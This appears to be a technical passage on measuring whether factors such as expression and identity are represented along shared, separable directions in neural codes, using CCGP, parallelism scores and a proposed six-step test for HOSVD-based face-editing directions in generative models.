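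Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions left out of its training. To measure CCGP for the context variable, Bernardi and colleagues trained a classifier on three of the four conditions in each context, tested it on the remaining two, one from each context, and averaged over all such choices. For faces, one could train a classifier to recognise smiles in images of Anna and Ben and test it on images of Chloe.

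The parallelism score compares directions instead. It pairs each condition in one context with a condition in the other, and scales the difference between each pair to a vector vᵢ of length one. With four pairs, the score is

max (1/6) Σ vᵢᵀvⱼ,

where the sum runs over the six pairs of vectors and the maximum is over all 24 ways to match the conditions. In a labelled table of faces the matching is already known, because each person's neutral code belongs with the same person's smiling code. The score is then the average cosine between different people's smile vectors.

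The two measures can disagree, as in this invented example. Anna's neutral code is (0, 0) and her smiling code is (2, 0), while Chloe's codes vary from row to row. The CCGP column gives a classifier's average accuracy when it is trained on one woman's codes and tested on the other's.

| Chloe neutral | Chloe smiling | Parallelism | CCGP | Same smile vector for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | (2, 5) | 1 | 100% | yes |
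| (5, 0) | (7, 0) | 1 | 50% | yes |
| (0, 5) | (3, 5) | 1 | 100% | no |
| (0, 5) | (0, 7) | 0 | 50% | no |

In the second row, Chloe differs from Anna along the smile direction. A classifier trained on Anna puts its boundary at 1 on the first coordinate and labels both of Chloe's faces as smiling. Yet adding (2, 0) turns either woman's neutral code into her smiling one. Bernardi and colleagues likewise warn that parallel directions don't guarantee generalisation if the directions for different variables are not perpendicular.

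In the third row, both measures give perfect scores although Chloe's smile vector is 50% longer than Anna's. Parallelism doesn't depend on length, and a classifier succeeds as long as the codes fall on the correct side of its boundary. So neither measure can establish that the factors add. For example, in the monkeys' brains, several variables had high CCGP, but linear classifiers could separate more groupings of the eight conditions than a purely additive arrangement with the same CCGP would allow.

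CCGP is nevertheless much stricter than ordinary decoding. Shortly after a picture appeared, a classifier trained on data from all the conditions could identify the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP for context was at chance.

Bernardi and colleagues used two kinds of random data to decide what counts as chance. One shuffled the condition labels separately for each neuron. The other moved the eight conditions to random positions but preserved their overall spread and much of the noise around them. The second is a more useful comparison for CCGP, because randomly placed conditions are often easy to decode but have no shared direction.

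The measure can give a clear negative result. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), a classifier learned from brain activity whether a participant's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It did not generalise to the position of prey that the participant had not chosen (CCGP = 0.44, p = 0.98).

### Use on artificial networks

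In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied both measures to Llama and Qwen models doing a text version of the monkeys' task with four nonsense words. After a change of context, a model that had inferred the hidden rule could learn from one mistake and respond correctly to words it had not yet seen in the new context. In sessions where this happened, the models' internal activations had the kind of geometry that CCGP and parallelism measure.

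They also trained the models further. Training on sequences from the task raised parallelism by about 33% and CCGP by about 13%. Training the higher layers directly towards this geometry made successful inference 2.7 times as common. The second result is better evidence that the geometry matters, because the training targeted the geometry rather than the task, though it may also have changed other things.

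In image models, *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) found that networks with more parallel attribute directions tended to recognise shapes better in new combinations. Parallelism was higher when the attributes in the training data were less dependent on each other. A low parallelism score may therefore come from the training data.

Parallelism can also fall because directions overlap. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) simulated samples that each combined broad and narrow concepts, and found that a related kind of parallelism between samples declined as the broad and narrow concepts' directions became less perpendicular. In the table above, overlap leaves parallelism at 1 because only the expression changes between a person's two codes.

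None of these studies uses an HOSVD, but they show how to compare a proposed direction across conditions, and a labelled data tensor makes this comparison easy.

### A test that could fail

The following procedure is a proposal for testing a direction n that supposedly changes only expression. Several of its steps have published precedents.

1. Find n without using the people who will test it.
2. Remove whole combinations from the table, such as Chloe's smile and Ben's anger, but keep every person and every expression in at least some of the remaining cells.
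3. Predict the missing codes with an additive model, a low-rank multilinear model and an unrestricted model.
4. Compare the interaction share of a complete table with its share after shuffling the expression labels.
5. Measure how much of n lies in the space of expression effects and how much in the space of person effects.
6. Add n to the codes of new faces, generate the images, and measure every other factor with instruments that played no part in finding n.

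The baseline for the prediction step should be the average of Chloe's remaining codes. Most variation between faces comes from identity, so a model could predict her smile fairly well just by getting her identity right.

As an example, suppose an expression multiplies each person's neutral code, by 3 for a smile and by 2 for anger:

| Person | Neutral | Smile | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 2 |
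| Ben | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Chloe | 4 | 12 | 8 |

We remove one of Chloe's codes at a time and fit each model to the other eight:

| Missing code | True value | Chloe's average | Additive model | Rank-one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Smile | 12 | 6 | 8.25 | 12 |

The smile code can distinguish the models, but the anger code cannot, because anger happens to be the average expression in this table. A real test should therefore remove many combinations.

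The unrestricted model gives every combination its own code, so it fits all the training cells exactly but cannot predict an empty one and uses the baseline instead. It becomes useful if there is a second photograph of Chloe smiling, because the difference between the codes of her two smiles shows how much error to expect from photography and inversion alone. If the additive model does as well as the second photograph, one smile vector is probably enough in code space. If the multilinear model does clearly better than the additive one, the right vector depends on the person in a regular way. If neither improves on Chloe's average, there is little evidence of a shared smile.

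Ordinary HOSVD cannot fit a table with gaps, so the multilinear model has to be fitted to the observed cells, for example by alternating least squares. The number of basis vectors to keep should be chosen on a separate set of missing combinations, because choosing it on the test cells would favour the multilinear model.

The closest precedent among vision models is a study of compositional generalisation by Uselis and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier for each factor on 10% of the combinations and tested it on another 10%. They also measured how well a sum of one vector per factor reproduced the embeddings, after rescaling them so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the result. The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. They did not fit a multilinear model, so it is unclear whether products of factors would explain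 much of the remaining variation.

### Shuffled labels and the location of a direction

For the fourth step, it is better to shuffle the expression labels separately within each person than to shuffle every code in the table. Shuffling within each person keeps that person's average code but removes anything that smiles have in common. Shuffling every code would make the test too easy, because it would destroy identity as well as expression.

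With P people, such shuffling leaves on average 1/P of the variation within people as an expression effect (about 1% for 100 people) and turns the rest into interaction. In a real table, the expression effect should account for a much larger share. If the table's interaction share is no lower than in most of 1,000 shuffled tables, the data don't support a shared expression direction. Even a low interaction share is not enough, since a small interaction can spoil an edit.

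For the fifth step, let Π be the projection onto the space spanned by the expression effects. The share of n that lies in this space is

‖Πn‖² / ‖n‖².

The same formula with the person effects gives the share in the person space. With 25 expressions and 100 people, the expression space has at most 24 dimensions and the person space at most 99. A random direction among 9,216 coordinates would have an average share of about 0.3% in the expression space and 1.1% in the person space. A good expression direction should have a large share in the expression space and a share no larger than chance in the person space.

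Both shares are needed because the spaces can overlap. In the example with Chloe's codes at (5, 0) and (7, 0), the smile direction lies entirely in both the expression space and the person space. Changing the units of the coordinates would change the shares, so the units have to be chosen beforehand.

The emotion directions of Haas and colleagues show why n must be computed from people outside the table. If the HOSVD keeps all the person and rotation vectors, each emotion direction is a weighted sum of the table's own expression effects, so it would lie entirely in the table's expression space however badly the generator entangled the factors. One could instead compute n from 50 people and the two spaces from the other 50.

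Uselis and colleagues made a related comparison of factor directions. In trained models, the average cosine was 0.53 to 0.55 between directions of the same factor and 0.09 to 0.12 between directions of different factors. In an untrained network, the average between different factors was 0.32. The untrained network also showed some separation, so a test needs an untrained network as a control.

### Measuring the edited images

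The first five steps concern only the codes. The last step checks what users see, and resembles the test in which Oldfield and colleagues measured hair colour, pitch and yaw after each edit. This step should cover as many factors as possible, including those with no mode in the table.

Haas and colleagues conclude that their method can change emotion or rotation without significantly affecting identity or other attributes. However, they measured identity numerically only after rotating the head, and they rely on example images to judge how emotion edits affect identity. They already had a method for estimating yaw from facial landmarks, which could also have shown whether a smile edit turned the head.

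The table summarises which parts of the procedure are new.

| Part of the test | Result that would count against n | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Predict missing combinations | the additive prediction is no better than the person's average | Uselis and colleagues test classifiers on unseen combinations; the comparison with a multilinear model is a proposal |
| Shuffle labels | the interaction share is no lower than in shuffled tables | Bernardi and colleagues use shuffled data for parallelism; its use for the interaction share is a proposal |
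| Locate n | much of n lies in the person space | proposal |
| Measure edited images | another factor changes | Oldfield and colleagues measure three attributes |

### How the results could mislead

Random inversion errors count as interaction, so they can make a good direction fail the test. Suppose that in a large table, person, expression and inversion error contribute 60, 20 and 20 units of variation. The table will seem to have about 20% interaction even if the factors add perfectly. Averaging two independently inverted photographs per cell would halve the error to 10 units out of 90, reducing the apparent interaction to about 11%.

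Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. If the encoder that Haas and colleagues used replaces unusual smiles with more typical ones, people's smile vectors will look more alike than their smiles are, and the test will partly measure the encoder. Comparing the generated images with the original photographs should show whether this has happened.

Even if the original table was complete, removing cells can make the factors correlated and bias estimates of their effects. For example, suppose three people have neutral codes of 1, 2 and 4, where Chloe's is 4, and a smile adds 2 to each. Without Chloe's smile, the average smiling code is 3.5 and the average neutral code is 2.33, so subtracting them gives a smile vector of only 1.17. Fitting the person and expression effects together recovers the correct value of 2.

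Unlabelled factors are harder to detect. If everyone in the database raises their chin when smiling, the chin movement becomes part of the expression effect. The additive model will predict the missing codes perfectly, the smile vectors will be parallel, and n will lie in the expression space. Exposing the problem requires measuring head pose in the edited images or using better photographs.

The models used to measure expression and identity have their own biases. The expression classifier that Haas and colleagues used often confused fear with surprise in the real photographs too, so an accurate fear edit should produce the same mixture of labels as real photographs of fear, not a perfect score. Likewise, a face recognition network may respond slightly to a smile, so the change in its identity score should be compared with the difference in score between real neutral and smiling photographs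 of the same person. Using two models trained on different data would further guard against these biases.

Finally, a generator can entangle factors whose codes are separate, as when GANSpace's wrinkle direction aged adults but not a child. An additive model would have predicted the edited codes exactly, so testing the codes would not have revealed the failure. Testing edited images of adults would not have revealed it either, and the database that Haas and colleagues used included only people aged 18 to 70. A successful test therefore supports the direction only for the kinds of face tested.

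### Validation against known factors

Neither of the StyleGAN papers by Haas and colleagues validates the HOSVD on images whose factors were set by a program. Vasilescu did use known viewpoints and lighting in face recognition experiments, but analysed pixels and measured recognition.

Bernardi and colleagues validated their measures on a small network, and their method is a useful model. They trained the network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the researchers expected only the two trained divisions to stand out. A linear classifier could decode all 35 almost perfectly, but only the two trained divisions had CCGP and parallelism clearly above the random comparisons.

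A similar validation for HOSVD could start with computer-generated faces that combine known identities, expressions and lighting. Researchers would train a generator on them, invert a complete set of images, and apply the six steps. They would need to repeat this with several generators because results from a single training run can be hard to reproduce, as Lang and colleagues point out.

The paper should also include a generator deliberately made to entangle the factors, for example by making every smile add wrinkles. If the smile direction in that generator also passes the procedure's test, the procedure cannot detect this kind of entanglement.
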